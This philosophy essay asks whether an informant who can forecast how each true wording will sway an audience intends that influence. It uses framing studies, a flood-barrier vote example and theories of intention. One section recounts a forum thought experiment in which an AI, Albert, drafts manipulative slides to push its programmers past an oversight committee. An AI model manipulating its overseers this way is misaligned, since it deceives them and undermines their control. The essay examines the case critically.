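# Whether foreseeing an audience's reaction makes every framing choice intentional influence

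## What is the excuse for framing effects, and why might foresight remove it?

A framing effect occurs when wording the same fact differently changes what people believe or choose. The term comes from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman and is now used in medicine, advertising, public policy and law. Framing effects raise a question about responsibility, because a speaker can influence an audience through wording even when everything they say is true. Common opinion is fairly lenient about this, on the grounds that people mostly use the words that come to mind, so a listener who happens to be swayed by them has little cause for complaint.

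The leniency seems to depend on the speaker not having planned the result. But a speaker who can predict how an audience will respond to each available wording is choosing among known results. Even an honest speaker might then be influencing people on purpose, whatever they say. Whether they are depends on how foreseeing an effect relates to intending it, and philosophers of action have long disagreed about that.

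In this report, "informant" means any speaker that tells an audience something true, such as a person, a hospital, a government agency or a computer program.

### Same facts, different words

A frame is one of several true ways of wording, ordering or emphasising the same content. A framing effect is the difference that the choice of frame makes to people's beliefs or decisions.

Some frames are logically equivalent, meaning they are true in exactly the same circumstances. A shop that charges less for cash can call the difference a discount for cash or a surcharge for credit. *Framing Effects Do Not Undermine Consent*, a philosophy paper mainly about medical consent, uses this example because some customers lean towards credit when they hear "discount" and towards cash when they hear "surcharge". Other frames differ in emphasis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation*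 (2018) gives the example of accurate nutrition figures on a food packet, which may lead shoppers to choose by health rather than taste.

Emphasis can carry information of its own. If a doctor dwells on one risk, the patient may reasonably take that as a sign that the risk is serious. And once a speaker leaves a fact out altogether, the content has changed, so the audience is no longer reacting to wording alone. Logically equivalent frames make for a cleaner case, because a person who chooses differently under the two descriptions cannot point to any difference in the facts described. Kahneman and Tversky (1984) treated this as a breach of "invariance", the requirement that preferences should not depend on how someone describes the options. (There is some dispute over whether a positive and a negative wording have exactly the same meaning. They are true in the same circumstances, which is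 enough here.)

The best-known demonstration comes from Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked people to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease outbreak expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Another group read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die. Under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would.

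The arithmetic is the same in both versions. Saving 200 out of 600 means losing 400, and a one-third chance of saving all 600 saves 200 on average, so both programmes have the same expected result. Yet 72% of the group that read about lives saved chose the safe programme, compared with only 22% of the group that read about deaths.

Each respondent saw only one version, so none was shown to contradict themselves. The inconsistency and the regularity both appear when the groups are compared. Tversky and Kahneman wrote in their abstract of "predictable shifts of preference", and a speaker could plan around a shift of 50 percentage points in a group without knowing how any particular listener will react.

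The standard everyday example comes from medicine. A surgeon can say that 90% of patients survive an operation or that 10% die, and patients are more likely to agree to the operation when they hear the survival figure. The surgeon has to tell the patient something, because consent is worth little without information. Giving both figures does not fully solve the problem, because she must say one first, and *Framing Effects Do Not Undermine Consent* cites evidence that order changes decisions too.

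### Did not know, did not aim, could not avoid

Say the surgeon tells a patient that 90% survive, and the patient, who would have refused on hearing that 10% die, agrees. Has she manipulated him? On an intent-based account of manipulation, that depends on what she intended. Influence counts as manipulation on such an account only if the influencer has a certain intention, and several of the definitions that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reviews are of this kind. Jason Hanna writes of the intentional use of non-rational means that make the target's deliberation worse. For Massimo Renzo the manipulator intentionally interferes with someone's efforts to respond to their reasons. Robert Noggle, in a 1996 paper, speaks of an attempt to make a person's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the norms that govern them, and nobody attempts a thing by accident. (Other theorists define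 manipulation without mentioning intention, for instance as hidden influence.)

People constantly affect one another by their tone, by what they mention first, and by which of two synonyms they happen to use. Without some condition such as intention, nearly every conversation would contain manipulation. But the definitions require different intentions. Hanna's manipulator intends to use a certain kind of means, while Renzo's intends the target to fall short in some way. So showing that a speaker intended to influence an audience removes one defence against the charge of manipulation, but doesn't by itself prove the charge.

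A speaker whose wording has influenced an audience might offer any of three excuses: "I did not know", "I did not aim at it" and "I could not avoid it". They are easy to confuse, mostly because in ordinary life they tend to be true together.

A surgeon who has never heard of framing effects does not know how saying "90% survive" would influence a patient. Nobody can aim at an effect they have no idea of, so we can conclude that she did not intend the influence without asking about her purposes.

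A better-read surgeon has no such cover. She knows that the survival figure raises the rate of consent, and she uses it anyway because the hospital's leaflet gives the number in that form. If she has an excuse, it is "I did not aim at it". She is claiming that the patient's agreement was a side effect, meaning a result of her action that was neither her goal nor a means to her goal. Side effects can be foreseen or unforeseen, and this one was foreseen. Compare a furniture seller described in *Framing Effects Do Not Undermine Consent*. He says truthfully that 90% of a certain couch last more than five years, and he puts it that way because he knows the customer is then more likely to buy. His sentence is much like the surgeon's, and he knows about as much as she does, but for him the sale is the goal and the wording is the means. (The paper's own verdict is that the customer's consent is valid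 all the same.)

"I could not avoid it" can mean that the speaker could not avoid having some effect, or that she could not avoid having this particular one. A surgeon who must inform a patient will inevitably have some effect through her choice of words, but if two true wordings are available, she can avoid having this particular effect. Some defenders of nudging, the practice of arranging choices to steer people without restricting them, rely on the first meaning. In what is known as the inevitability argument, they reason that because every setting influences people somehow, arranging it deliberately is permissible.

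Foresight removes the excuse "I did not know" by definition. It also weakens "I could not avoid it". An informant who cannot predict effects can avoid a particular one only by luck, but a forecast lets them avoid it on purpose, as long as another frame would have a different effect. They can still say that some effect was unavoidable. It is much less obvious what foresight does to the third excuse, "I did not aim at it".

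### A vote on a flood barrier

A small example makes the question easier to handle. The numbers in it are invented.

A town is about to vote, by simple majority, on whether to keep a flood barrier. An informant has to tell the public the relevant fact, which is how often the barrier fails, and can forecast what share of voters will support keeping the barrier under each of four ways of framing that fact.

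| Frame | What the informant tells the public | Forecast support |
|---|---|---|
| A | "It holds in 95 years of 100" | 64% |
| B | "It is overtopped in 5 years of 100" | 46% |
| C | Both sentences, A first | 58% |
| D | Both sentences, B first | 52% |

The reference belief is the belief an audience would reach from the content alone after careful thought. For comparison, if the voters held this belief, 51% of them would support the barrier.

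The choice between A and B moves support by 18 points and decides the vote, since the barrier survives under A and falls under B. Giving both sentences, as C and D do, shrinks the gap to 6 points, and the barrier survives whichever comes first, though this is partly luck. If every forecast had been four points lower, support would have been 54% under C and 48% under D, and the order of two true sentences would have decided the vote.

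None of the frames yields exactly 51%. D comes closest, at 52%. Frame A leads to the same decision as careful thought would, but with 13 points more support, so an informant can get the "right" result through a fairly distorted public view. Frame B leads to a different decision, but its level of support is closer to 51% than A's.

### The argument in steps

The case for saying that foresight turns every framing choice into intentional influence runs like this:

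1. An informant who reports the content at all has to use some frame.
2. A highly predictive informant knows what each available frame will do to the audience.
3. Whoever knowingly picks a frame decides on its effect.
4. Whoever decides on an effect intends it.
5. Therefore, whenever a highly predictive informant picks a frame, the resulting influence on the audience is intentional.

Step 1 is fairly safe. The informant could say nothing, but the effect of silence can be forecast too, and surgeons and flood agencies usually have a duty to speak. Step 2 assumes that the informant can predict the audience's reaction, which real informants can do to different degrees. The argument probably doesn't need perfect forecasts. A surgeon who knows only that the survival figure raises consent, but not by how much, already knows something about what she is choosing. If the argument works against an informant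 who knows the exact percentages, it may well work in some weaker form against anyone who has read a little psychology.

Steps 3 and 4 are the controversial ones. Step 3 relies on the principle of holistic decision, on which whoever decides on an act after weighing a known effect of it also decides on that effect. On this view, an informant who studies the table, notices that A will save the barrier, and says A has decided to save the barrier by saying A. There is no separate decision about wording alone. Step 3 goes further than the principle, though, since an informant might know an effect without weighing it. Step 4 applies the decision-to-intention principle that a person intends whatever they decide to do. This sounds close to a truism, since deciding is the usual way to form an intention.

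Taken together, though, the two principles imply that a well-informed person who weighs the results of an act before performing it would have no foreseen but unintended side effects. The person would have decided on every known result, welcome or not, and therefore intended it. This applies far beyond framing, and it suggests that "decides" may have two meanings in the argument. In step 3 it could mean only that the informant knowingly settles what will happen, while in step 4 it has to mean that the informant adopts the result as something to bring about. If its meaning changes between the steps, the conclusion does not follow.

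This matters a good deal for intent-based accounts of manipulation. After reading the table, a partisan might say A to save the barrier, a scrupulous official might say D because it comes nearest to 51%, and a clerk might say C because the agency always states the good news first. If step 5 is right, all three influence the voters intentionally, so an intention to influence no longer distinguishes the partisan from the clerk. One could then call all three manipulators, which seems harsh on the clerk, or define manipulation by something more specific than an intention to influence.

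### Albert and his programmers

An informal version of this conclusion appeared in August 2014 on LessWrong, a web forum about rationality and artificial intelligence. In *What should a friendly AI do, in this situation?*, Douglas Reay (2014) told a story about Albert, a young AI whose programmers let it improve itself slowly and under close supervision. Albert discovers that a Japanese financial company is letting another AI, Bertram, improve as fast as it can, which Albert judges to be a serious threat. It prepares slides for the programmers that are as accurate and neutral as it can make them. It then models their reaction and predicts that they will stick to a contract requiring an oversight committee to approve any speeding-up, which Albert thinks would be a mistake. So it drafts a second set of slides that echoes phrases from horror films the programmers have seen and exploits their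 poor grasp of exponential growth. Albert predicts that these slides will work. Reay asked which set a truly friendly AI would show.

The story treats one set of slides as transparent and the other as manipulative. A commenter, VAuroch, argued that a predictor as good as Albert cannot be merely transparent. VAuroch wrote that merely changing the format of truthful data is manipulation, and so is presenting conclusions as slides rather than plain text, if the AI has worked out that people will respond differently. More generally, VAuroch argued that anyone who can reliably predict your actions from what they tell you "cannot help but manipulate you", because they know beforehand how the information will influence you.

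This moves straight from known influence to manipulation. Steps 3 and 4 fill part of the gap, but they reach only intentional influence. The story also gives some reason for caution. Albert wrote the neutral slides before modelling anyone's reaction, so the forecast had no part in their wording, whereas the second set came from using the forecast to search for something that would work. But VAuroch has a point that once the model has run, Albert cannot show even the neutral slides without knowing that the programmers will then defer to the committee, so ignorance no longer excuses either set.

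Several of the direct replies were tangential, including a long quarrel about VAuroch's use of the word "must". One commenter thought that Albert didn't need to communicate perfectly as long as nobody acted until Albert and the programmers were satisfied that they understood each other. Someone replied that humans cannot achieve this even among themselves.

Other comments in the thread are more useful because they in effect try to restore one of Albert's excuses. One commenter argued that a friendly AI has no business simulating how it could best manipulate people, so its makers should not let it. This would restore the excuse of ignorance. An objector asked how the AI could then tell whether a commitment against manipulation was worth making, and added that an AI with no intention to manipulate would still simulate the results to check. That objection already relies on the assumption that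 an AI can foresee an effect without intending it, which contradicts the numbered argument.

Another commenter focused on the AI's aims instead, arguing that a properly designed system would halt Albert as soon as it began to optimise within a prediction that included the programmers' reactions. Someone replied by asking whether an AI that wants anything from its programmers, even information about their values, wouldn't be doing that constantly, and how anyone could tell which cases were innocent. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, a later forum post, still describes the manipulability of human desires as an unsolved problem for AI design. It adds that people's own distinction between guidance and manipulation is incoherent and involves mistaken intuitions about free will.

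*User maximization* (Yudkowsky, 2016), a short note on AI design, still offers a partial answer to the question about innocent cases. Suppose an AI picks the policy that makes it most likely to carry out the user's instructions. It has a reason to get the user to give easier instructions if its decision rule treats them as something the policy can change, but not if the rule treats them as fixed. The AI can predict the user in any amount of detail either way, so what matters is whether the prediction feeds into its choice.

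The same contrast is possible in the town with the flood barrier. One informant uses frame A because its forecast support, 64%, is the highest of the four. Another has the same forecasts but uses A because it is the shortest. Both know that 64% of the voters will back the barrier as a result. According to steps 3 and 4, both intend this equally. Anyone who finds that hard to believe about the second informant needs to say which step is false.

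## Does knowing that a frame will have an effect mean intending it?

One informant, the partisan, uses frame A to get its 64% support. Another, the editor, uses it because it is short. At least two eminent philosophers would have agreed that both intend the 64%, or would at least have accepted that wording.

### The wide sense of "intention"

In the nineteenth century, Henry Sidgwick proposed in *Methods of Ethics* that in exact moral or legal discussion "intention" should cover every consequence a person foresees as certain or probable. His reason was that people cannot escape blame for a bad result they foresaw by pleading that they did not desire it, either for its own sake or as a means to something else. Such results, he thought, are "clearly chosen or willed by us". By this definition, the editor intends the 64% just as the partisan does, and the two differ only in motive.

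Sidgwick recommended using "intention" to cover all foreseen effects, but his reason shows only that people are responsible for what they foresee. It would follow that they intend those effects if people were responsible only for what they intend, but that is false. A driver who forgets to check the mirror is responsible for the resulting collision, though he neither intended nor foresaw it. So we can hold the editor responsible for the 64% and still ask whether she intends it. Anyone who adopts Sidgwick's usage will also want another word for the difference between her and the partisan. If that word is "motive", an intent-based account of manipulation can be restated in terms of motive.

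Jeremy Bentham had earlier used the word almost as widely, but he distinguished two kinds of intention. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, a consequence is "directly" intentional if the prospect of producing it was one of the causes that led the person to act. It is "obliquely" intentional if the person foresaw it as likely but the prospect of producing it was not one of those causes. His example is the death of King William II, whom Sir Walter Tyrrel shot on a stag hunt. If Tyrrel shoots at the stag with no wish to kill the king, but sees that he is as likely to kill one as the other, he kills the king with oblique intention. If he shoots the king out of hatred, or in order to rob the body, the intention is direct, even though in the robbery the death is only a means.

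The partisan directly intends the 64%, as a means to saving the barrier, while the editor intends it only obliquely. Bentham would say that both intend it, but the excuse "I did not aim at it" relies on his distinction between the two kinds of intention. A defender of the editor can therefore agree with Bentham and still say that the editor did not aim at the 64%.

### What would count as failure

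The main opposing tradition grew up around the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a foreseen side effect when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as an end or a means. Di Nucci, in *Double Effect and Terror Bombing*, quotes Thomas Aquinas as an early source. Aquinas wrote that nothing stops an act from having two effects, one intended and the other "beside the intention". Elizabeth Anscombe, whose *Intention* (1957) did much to shape the modern debate, also sharply distinguished intending an effect from foreseeing it, even with certainty.

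The usual illustration is a pair of wartime pilots from Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). Terror Bomber bombs a school to kill the children, terrorise the population and so weaken the enemy. Strategic Bomber bombs a munitions plant, knowing that this will also destroy the school next door and kill the children inside. He has worried about their deaths and concluded that the damage to the enemy outweighs them. Both pilots expect the deaths, but only Terror Bomber seems to intend them.

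One way to say what separates the pilots is to ask what would count as failure. Duff, in *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability*, proposes that if an intended effect does not occur, the action has at least partly failed, whereas a side effect makes no difference to success either way. If the children somehow survived, Terror Bomber's raid would have failed and Strategic Bomber's would not. Likewise, if frame A produced only 46% support, the partisan would have failed, while the editor would still have a short notice. (The partisan would be content with 55%, so strictly he intends a majority and not the exact figure.)

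Di Nucci doubts that the pilots' case is as clear as it looks. Suppose both pilots want to weaken the enemy, believe that killing the children and destroying the plant would each do so, and know that neither can happen without the other. They share all their aims and beliefs about what leads to what, so it is unclear where the difference in intention comes from. The same puzzle arises for framing. Suppose two informants both like short notices, hope the barrier survives, and know that A serves both wishes. If one says she chose A for its length and the other says he chose it for the votes, a real difference in their intentions would have to involve more than what they say about themselves.

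A second complication is that Bratman denies only that Strategic Bomber intends to kill the children, not that he kills them intentionally. *Two Faces of Intention* (Bratman 1984) argues for this distinction with a case that does not involve side effects. A man plays two video games at once, guiding a missile towards a target in each. Hitting either target wins a prize, but he knows that the games are linked so that nobody can hit both. He hits one, and surely hits it intentionally. But his attitude to both targets was the same, so if he intended to hit this one, he also intended to hit the other, and it would be irrational to intend both when he knew he could not hit both. It seems that he hit the target intentionally without having intended to hit that target in particular.

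According to Duff, to say that someone did something intentionally is to hold them responsible for it. A person who crosses a snowy lawn knows they will leave footprints, but it is odd to say they leave them intentionally unless there was some reason not to. If there was, we can ask them to justify leaving them. By this standard, the editor influences the voters intentionally if she ought to have considered the effect on them, whatever her aim was.

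So the conclusion of the numbered argument, that the influence is "intentional", could be true even if step 4 is false. How much this matters depends on the definition of manipulation. Noggle's definition requires an attempt, and the editor isn't attempting to influence the vote. Renzo's requires intentional interference, which could include interference that is knowing but not deliberate.

### Three marks of an intention

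Bratman explains the difference between intending an effect and merely foreseeing it by the role an intention plays in planning. Someone who intends an effect has to work out how to bring it about, rules out other plans that conflict with that intention, and normally tries to make the effect happen.

Suppose the forecast is wrong this time, and frame A leaves support at 46%. The partisan will look for another way to get a majority, perhaps by using a photograph of the last flood or having a popular mayor read out the notice. The editor has no reason to do the same, because she hasn't failed at anything she was trying to do.

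Or suppose the town asks each of them to help organise a public debate that they know will bring support down to 49%. The partisan cannot rationally agree while he still intends to save the barrier, but the editor can agree without giving anything up. Their efforts also differ, since the partisan follows the polls and adjusts what he says, while the editor counts words. On all three marks, then, he intends the effect on the vote and she does not. This partly answers Di Nucci's puzzle, because two people with the same wishes and beliefs can still have settled on different things, and the difference shows in what they would go on to do.

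The scrupulous official, who picked D to keep support near 51%, does meet the test. If D produced 60% support, the official would look for a better wording. The official would also reject plans that pushed support away from 51%, and would watch the polls. All three marks are present, so the official intends an effect on the voters as fully as the partisan does, although it is a more respectable effect. Only the editor, and the clerk who puts good news first out of habit, can say that they didn't aim at any effect.

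That doesn't make the editor a better person than the partisan. Bratman points out that Strategic Bomber might well have bombed the school if that had been his only option. Similarly, an editor who doesn't intend to sway the vote today might do so without hesitation if someone asked her to.

### Ben and the gas

The marks count against step 4, but they don't settle the matter, because the two principles behind steps 3 and 4 are hard to give up. *Contrastive Intentions* (Peet 2023) uses a grim example to show why.

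A billionaire offers Ben $3,000,000 to pump poisonous gas into a house. The payment depends only on the house filling with gas. Ben starts pumping, then discovers that a family inside will die if he goes on. He does not want to kill anyone, but he wants the money, so he reluctantly carries on and the family dies.

Nearly everyone would say that Ben killed the family intentionally, but it seems wrong to say that he intended to kill them. Joshua Knobe found that most lay people draw the same line in similar cases. The three marks support the view that Ben did not intend the deaths. He does not have to work out how to kill the family, he need not avoid plans that would let them live, and he makes no effort aimed at their deaths, so he would do nothing to stop them if they climbed out of a window.

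The principle of holistic decision, however, implies that Ben decided to kill them. He knew that pumping would kill them, thought seriously about that, and decided to pump. Bratman defends a version of this principle as a matter of "clear-headedness and intellectual honesty". Someone who has thought about an effect while deciding whether to act should see that the choice is between whole scenarios, each including its effects. He calls the resulting difficulty the problem of the package deal. The decision-to-intention principle then implies that Ben intended to kill them. This second principle is plausible too. As Peet observes, to decide is to settle what to do, and an intention seems to be just the state of having settled it. It is hard to make sense of a request to decide to do something without intending to do it.

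Together, the principles imply that Ben intends to kill the family after all. By the same reasoning, an editor who has read the table and thought about the vote intends the 64%. We have to reject or qualify one of the principles, or accept these conclusions.

### Leaving the effect out of the decision

Gilbert Harman and Stewart Goetz both reject holistic decision. In *Side Effects and the Structure of Deliberation*, Rozeboom (2015) explains their reasons and argues that neither argument succeeds. Harman thought that a decision should contain only an end and the means to it, because people can keep track of side effects in their beliefs and including them in the decision too would waste mental effort. On this view, the editor decides to publish a short notice and merely believes that 64% will support the barrier.

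Rozeboom replies with the case of a father who cannot both pick up his child from school and get to a job interview. He decides to go to the interview but, out of discomfort, treats leaving the child at school as something he predicts rather than decides. He doesn't seem to have really settled what to do. Believing that the child will be left at school cannot settle it for him, because people who learn of a serious bad consequence after making a decision may become unsettled again, and learning of it just means coming to believe it will happen. To conclude their deliberation, they need to become willing to accept the consequence, and this takes a decision.

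I find this persuasive for an informant who has hesitated. If someone first avoids frame A because it will make the voters too confident, then uses it while treating the 64% like a weather forecast, they are doing what the father does. But the argument covers only considerations the person gave weight to. Rozeboom extends it from costs to benefits, arguing that a rational decision also includes whatever the person sees as good about the action. That still leaves out an effect the editor knows about but counts neither for nor against A, so step 3 fails for an indifferent informant.

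It is awkward that not caring about an effect can keep it from being intended. In a longer version of the same paper, Peet (2022) admits that if killing the family meant nothing to Ben, it would play no part in his reasoning and he would not intend it. Peet notes that Anscombe denied that an indifferent poisoner in a similar case even poisons people intentionally. He replies that such a person is hard to imagine. But it is easy to imagine a press officer who doesn't care about a few points of support in a local vote, and some probably don't. We may want to say that they should have cared, but being negligent about an effect doesn't mean intending it.

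Goetz rejected holistic decision for a different reason. He held that a decision includes only the features of an action that the person counts as reasons for doing it, since only those can explain the decision. A decision therefore excludes unwelcome side effects but may include welcome ones. Suppose the editor privately hopes that the barrier survives and counts the 64% as a small point in favour of A. On Goetz's view, she may then have decided on the 64%, and by the decision-to-intention principle she would intend it.

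Rozeboom gives an example of why a welcome effect may not be an intended one. A mother considers asking her supervisor for the Fourth of July off to watch her son march in a parade. She notices, with some pleasure, that the request will distract the supervisor from her colleagues' poor work. She expects and wants this effect, but it may still be only a side effect, because it isn't why she is asking for the day off. Sidgwick, however, thought that someone who desires an end and knows their action will promote it cannot refuse to act from that desire. He may be right that the editor can't be sure how far her hopes moved her, but it doesn't follow that they did.

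### Deciding on more than one intends

Bratman takes the other way out, which is to keep holistic decision and deny that people intend everything they decide on. On his view, the editor chooses the whole package, the short notice together with the 64%, but she need not intend the 64%. An effect stays out of her intention when she has a standing policy that conflicts with intending it, such as a policy of not steering elections.

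Critics have raised two objections to the filter. Rozeboom objects that without such a policy, nothing keeps the side effect out of a person's intention, so they would seem to intend the whole package. Yet surely anyone can foresee a side effect without intending it, whether or not they have the right policy. Peet objects that even when a person has such a policy, it may have an exception that covers the case. If it doesn't, a person who knowingly acts against their own policy seems inconsistent, and leaving the offending part out of their intention hardly removes the inconsistency.

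These objections seem especially strong for framing. Suppose two agencies consider the forecast and then publish frame A for brevity. One has a written code of neutrality and the other does not. If the filter alone determined intention, the second agency would intend to influence the vote and the first would not, because of a document that had no effect on what either published. It is better to judge intention by the three marks. The editor would not try something else if A failed to raise support, whether or not she has a policy.

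Rozeboom reaches the same conclusion without a filter. He argues that people who deliberate about an option already have a provisional intention, of the form "do this in order to achieve that, provided I decide to". They must give the option some end, because otherwise they could not weigh the reasons for and against it. When they decide, the condition is met and the intention becomes an ordinary one. The decision also covers the side effects, since it has to settle everything that made them hesitate, but the intention leaves them out because keeping track of the means to every side effect would be a needless burden.

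On this account, each informant's intention in the flood barrier case depends on the end they assigned to the frame while considering it. The editor considered saying A in order to inform people briefly, and the partisan considered saying A in order to save the barrier. Their decisions may be equally holistic and their intentions still different. Peet objects that the account gives up the idea that intentions are the conclusions of practical reasoning, which he considers a serious drawback. He also doubts that merely accepting a side effect takes less mental effort than intending it. The second objection is fair, but the account could survive without the claim about effort, since it relies mainly on the end that a person assigns to an option.

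A harder case is an editor who uses the forecast only to break ties. Suppose two frames are equally short, and the forecast is 64% support for keeping the barrier with one and 46% with the other. She picks the first because she would like the barrier to survive, but she would never have used a longer notice to influence the vote. Saying either that she intends the 64% or that she doesn't seems to leave something out.

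### Rather than what?

Peet offers a useful solution that keeps both principles. He treats intention as a relation between a person, an action and an alternative, where the usual view relates a person only to an action. Ben intends to kill the family *rather than stop pumping*. He does not intend to kill them *rather than let them live*, because if he could go on pumping while they escaped, he would gladly do so without revising any of his plans.

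A contrastive intention of this kind is a partial commitment, like a preference, which ranks one thing above another without ranking it above everything. People who say without qualification that someone intends a thing normally mean an all-out intention, one that holds against every alternative. Ben has no such intention to kill, which is why "Ben intended to kill the family" sounds false. But he has made a qualified decision to kill them, and a qualified decision leads to a qualified intention. The principles still hold in this weaker form. Similarly, the man with the two video games intends to hit the first target rather than neither and the second rather than neither, and those intentions are consistent.

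The editor's intention now depends on the contrast. One possible intention is "64% rather than silence". She has it if she has considered the effect and would rather accept it than publish nothing, but so does almost every conscientious speaker who can forecast an effect. A surgeon has a similar intention when she accepts that any wording will move her patient and speaks because consent requires it. If this kind of intention were enough for step 5, the step would be true but rather uninteresting.

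The more telling contrast is "64% rather than 46%". The editor picks A over B knowing what each will do, but this doesn't show that she intends 64% rather than 46%. Ben also knows that the family will live if he stops pumping, yet he doesn't intend to kill them rather than let them live. Similarly, the editor intends 64% support rather than a longer notice. If A's wording produced B's 46%, she would still use it, whereas the partisan would not. The editor who breaks ties does intend 64% rather than 46% when both frames are equally short, but not 64% rather than a shorter notice with 46%. The contrastive view can therefore describe her as steering the voters only when doing so doesn't require a longer notice.

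This result depends on describing the alternatives finely. If we describe them as packages, so that A-with-64% competes with B-with-46%, the editor intends the first package rather than the second, and so does everyone who picks A with the table in front of them. In the thread about Albert, VAuroch was in effect counting packages. A well-informed speaker does select one package over another, but we can't infer from that choice which part of the package the speaker was selecting for.

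A merely contrastive intention may also not deserve the name, because it doesn't control conduct or exclude conflicting plans as an ordinary intention does. Peet thinks this worry is mostly terminological and argues that such an intention still plays a part in a person's planning. Ben, for example, has to find a way to overcome his scruples, perhaps by looking away or picturing his life after the payment. An uneasy surgeon might have to steel herself a little before quoting the survival figure. The editor probably doesn't have to, so she may lack even this weak kind of intention.

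### Whether certainty makes a difference

So far both informants have known exactly what A would do, but an effect as certain as the 64% can still be a side effect.

The failure test doesn't support the claim that knowing a frame will have an effect means intending it. Duff describes a terrorist who plants a bomb only to damage property but is as sure of causing death as someone who intends to kill. Her plan would not fail if nobody died, so she does not intend the deaths. Intention doesn't require certainty either. A poor shot who aims at a distant target intends to hit it, and a partisan who uses frame A to save the barrier intends to save it, even if he thinks A has only one chance in ten of working.

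Roderick Chisholm proposed a principle that would give foresight a larger role. If a rational person acts to bring about one thing, and believes that doing so will also bring about another, then they intend the two together. The editor would intend "a short notice and 64% support". Chisholm concluded only that the second thing is part of what the person intends, not that they intend it by itself. Duff replies that "and" wrongly suggests that the person acts for the sake of both, and proposes "despite" where the side effect is a reason against acting. An attentive editor intends to publish the shortest notice despite the extra support it will create. This seems a fair description of her, since she foresaw the effect and went ahead, but the effect was not her purpose.

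Certainty does affect what a speaker can say afterwards to excuse herself. Duff notes that a person who thinks a harm is merely probable can still hope it won't happen, while a person who is certain of it can only idly wish. If a surgeon knows only that quoting the survival figure tends to raise consent, she can say she hoped this patient wouldn't be swayed by it. She couldn't offer that excuse if she had predicted the patient's reaction with certainty.

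Better prediction also affects the decision. If the editor thinks wording A might or might not save the barrier, she can choose A without deciding whether the barrier survives. Once she knows the outcome, she can't rationally treat the wording as settled and the vote as open, at least if she has thought about both. Better prediction therefore strengthens step 3, but not step 4, which moves from decision to intention.

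Certainty also makes it harder to tell the two informants apart. The partisan would try something else if A failed to raise support, but if his forecasts are always right, A never fails. He therefore never has to change course, and he and the editor can publish the same notice year after year.

### Effects that are too close to disown

Duff imagines someone who decapitates Pat to test a new guillotine and insists that Pat's death was only a side effect. In another of his examples, a man blows up a plane in mid-air for the insurance money on its cargo and doesn't care whether the passengers die. Neither plan requires a death as such, but it would be absurd to deny that both people intend to kill. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness. Rozeboom distinguishes it from the puzzle about decisions, which seems to imply that every considered side effect is intended. The problem of closeness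 concerns effects so bound up with the plan that we want to count them as intended anyway.

It is hard to say how close a foreseen effect must be to an intended one before it counts as intended too. Certainty cannot be the test, because a person can drink a bottle of whisky knowing it will cause a hangover without intending the hangover. Logical connection works as a test in some cases. Someone who intends to conceal a corpse also intends to prevent its burial, because a burial would mean the concealment had failed. But it is logically possible for a plane to explode without its passengers dying. Duff considers whether the passengers' deaths are part of destroying the plane and its contents, or whether two effects are inseparable when one cannot possibly occur without the other, but he admits he is uncertain.

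By any of these tests, the vote is a fairly distant effect of the frame. The town could print "It holds in 95 years of 100" and find that nobody read it. A reliable forecast makes the connection between frame and vote more certain but no closer. Other effects are closer. A surgeon who says "I meant to tell you that 90% survive, but not to draw your attention to survival" sounds evasive, because putting the figure in terms of survival is very nearly the same as drawing attention to survival. If she adds that she did not mean to obtain consent, she may well be telling the truth. So an informant can be unable to credibly deny intending a frame's first effects and still be able to deny intending the later ones.

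Closeness is a bigger problem when the partisan uses it in his own defence. On several intent-based accounts, a manipulator must intend some fault in the other person's thinking. The partisan can say that he wanted the voters' support but did not want them to reason badly, and that their bad reasoning was a side effect. He can add that he would have been just as pleased if they had thought carefully and 64% had still been in favour.

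Jonathan Bennett used the same move against double effect. He suggested that Terror Bomber needs the civilians only to seem dead until the war is over, so he can say that he does not intend their actual deaths. McMahan (1994) likewise asks whether a terror bomber necessarily intends that the civilians come to harm. *Plans and their Accomplishment*, a paper on double effect, gives Bennett the simple answer that the bomber's chosen means of making the civilians seem dead is to make them dead, so he does intend their deaths. A similar answer works against the partisan up to a point. His chosen means of getting support is to have people respond to the wording, and he picked A because they respond to it more favourably than the content warrants. But the paper warns that the simple answer does not deal with more sophisticated cases, and a more sophisticated partisan might know that A raises support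 without having any view about whether the extra support comes from bad reasoning.

*The Intend/Foresee Distinction and the Problem of "Closeness"* describes two general strategies. The first, which follows a suggestion of Anscombe and Philippa Foot, is to argue that the harm is too close to the intended means for anyone to aim at one without aiming at the other. The second, from Warren Quinn, is to ask whether the person intends to involve someone in their plan as a means, while foreseeing that the involvement will be harmful, rather than whether they intend the harm itself.

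Quinn's approach fits framing fairly well. The partisan needs the voters to react to his wording, and if he foresees that this reaction will lead them away from what careful thought would support, he can't excuse himself by saying that he never wanted them to reason badly. The editor foresees the same reaction but doesn't rely on it, and she would still have her short notice if the voters ignored the wording.

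## How could one tell whether a true frame was chosen for its effect?

The partisan and the editor publish the same seven words about the flood barrier, and in each case 64% of voters then support it. Neither the notice nor the vote shows which of them chose the words for their effect. Asking whether they meant to influence anybody wouldn't help much, because anyone who sets out to inform the public means to influence it.

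### Informing people already influences them

Grice (1957), in *Meaning*, argued that a speaker who tells a hearer something intends the hearer to form a belief, and to form it partly by recognising that intention. In one of his examples, a man who shows Mr X a photograph of somebody being too familiar with Mrs X isn't telling him anything, because Mr X would draw the same conclusion if he had come across the photograph by accident. If the man draws a picture of the scene instead, he is telling Mr X something, because Mr X learns from the drawing only if he realises that the man is trying to inform him and isn't just doodling.

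On this account, informing people requires intending to affect their beliefs. The editor and the partisan both want the voters to believe that the water overtops the barrier in 5 years out of 100. If their intentions differ, they must differ over the extra 18-point shift in support between frames A and B.

Grice also distinguished the belief a speaker means to produce from any further effect the speaker hopes the belief will have. If someone gives a man information to get him to do something, what they want him to do is not part of what they mean. Grice was thinking of effects that depend on the belief alone, so his distinction doesn't cover the 18-point difference in support. Both frames give voters the same figure, and if support depended only on believing it, support would be the same under both.

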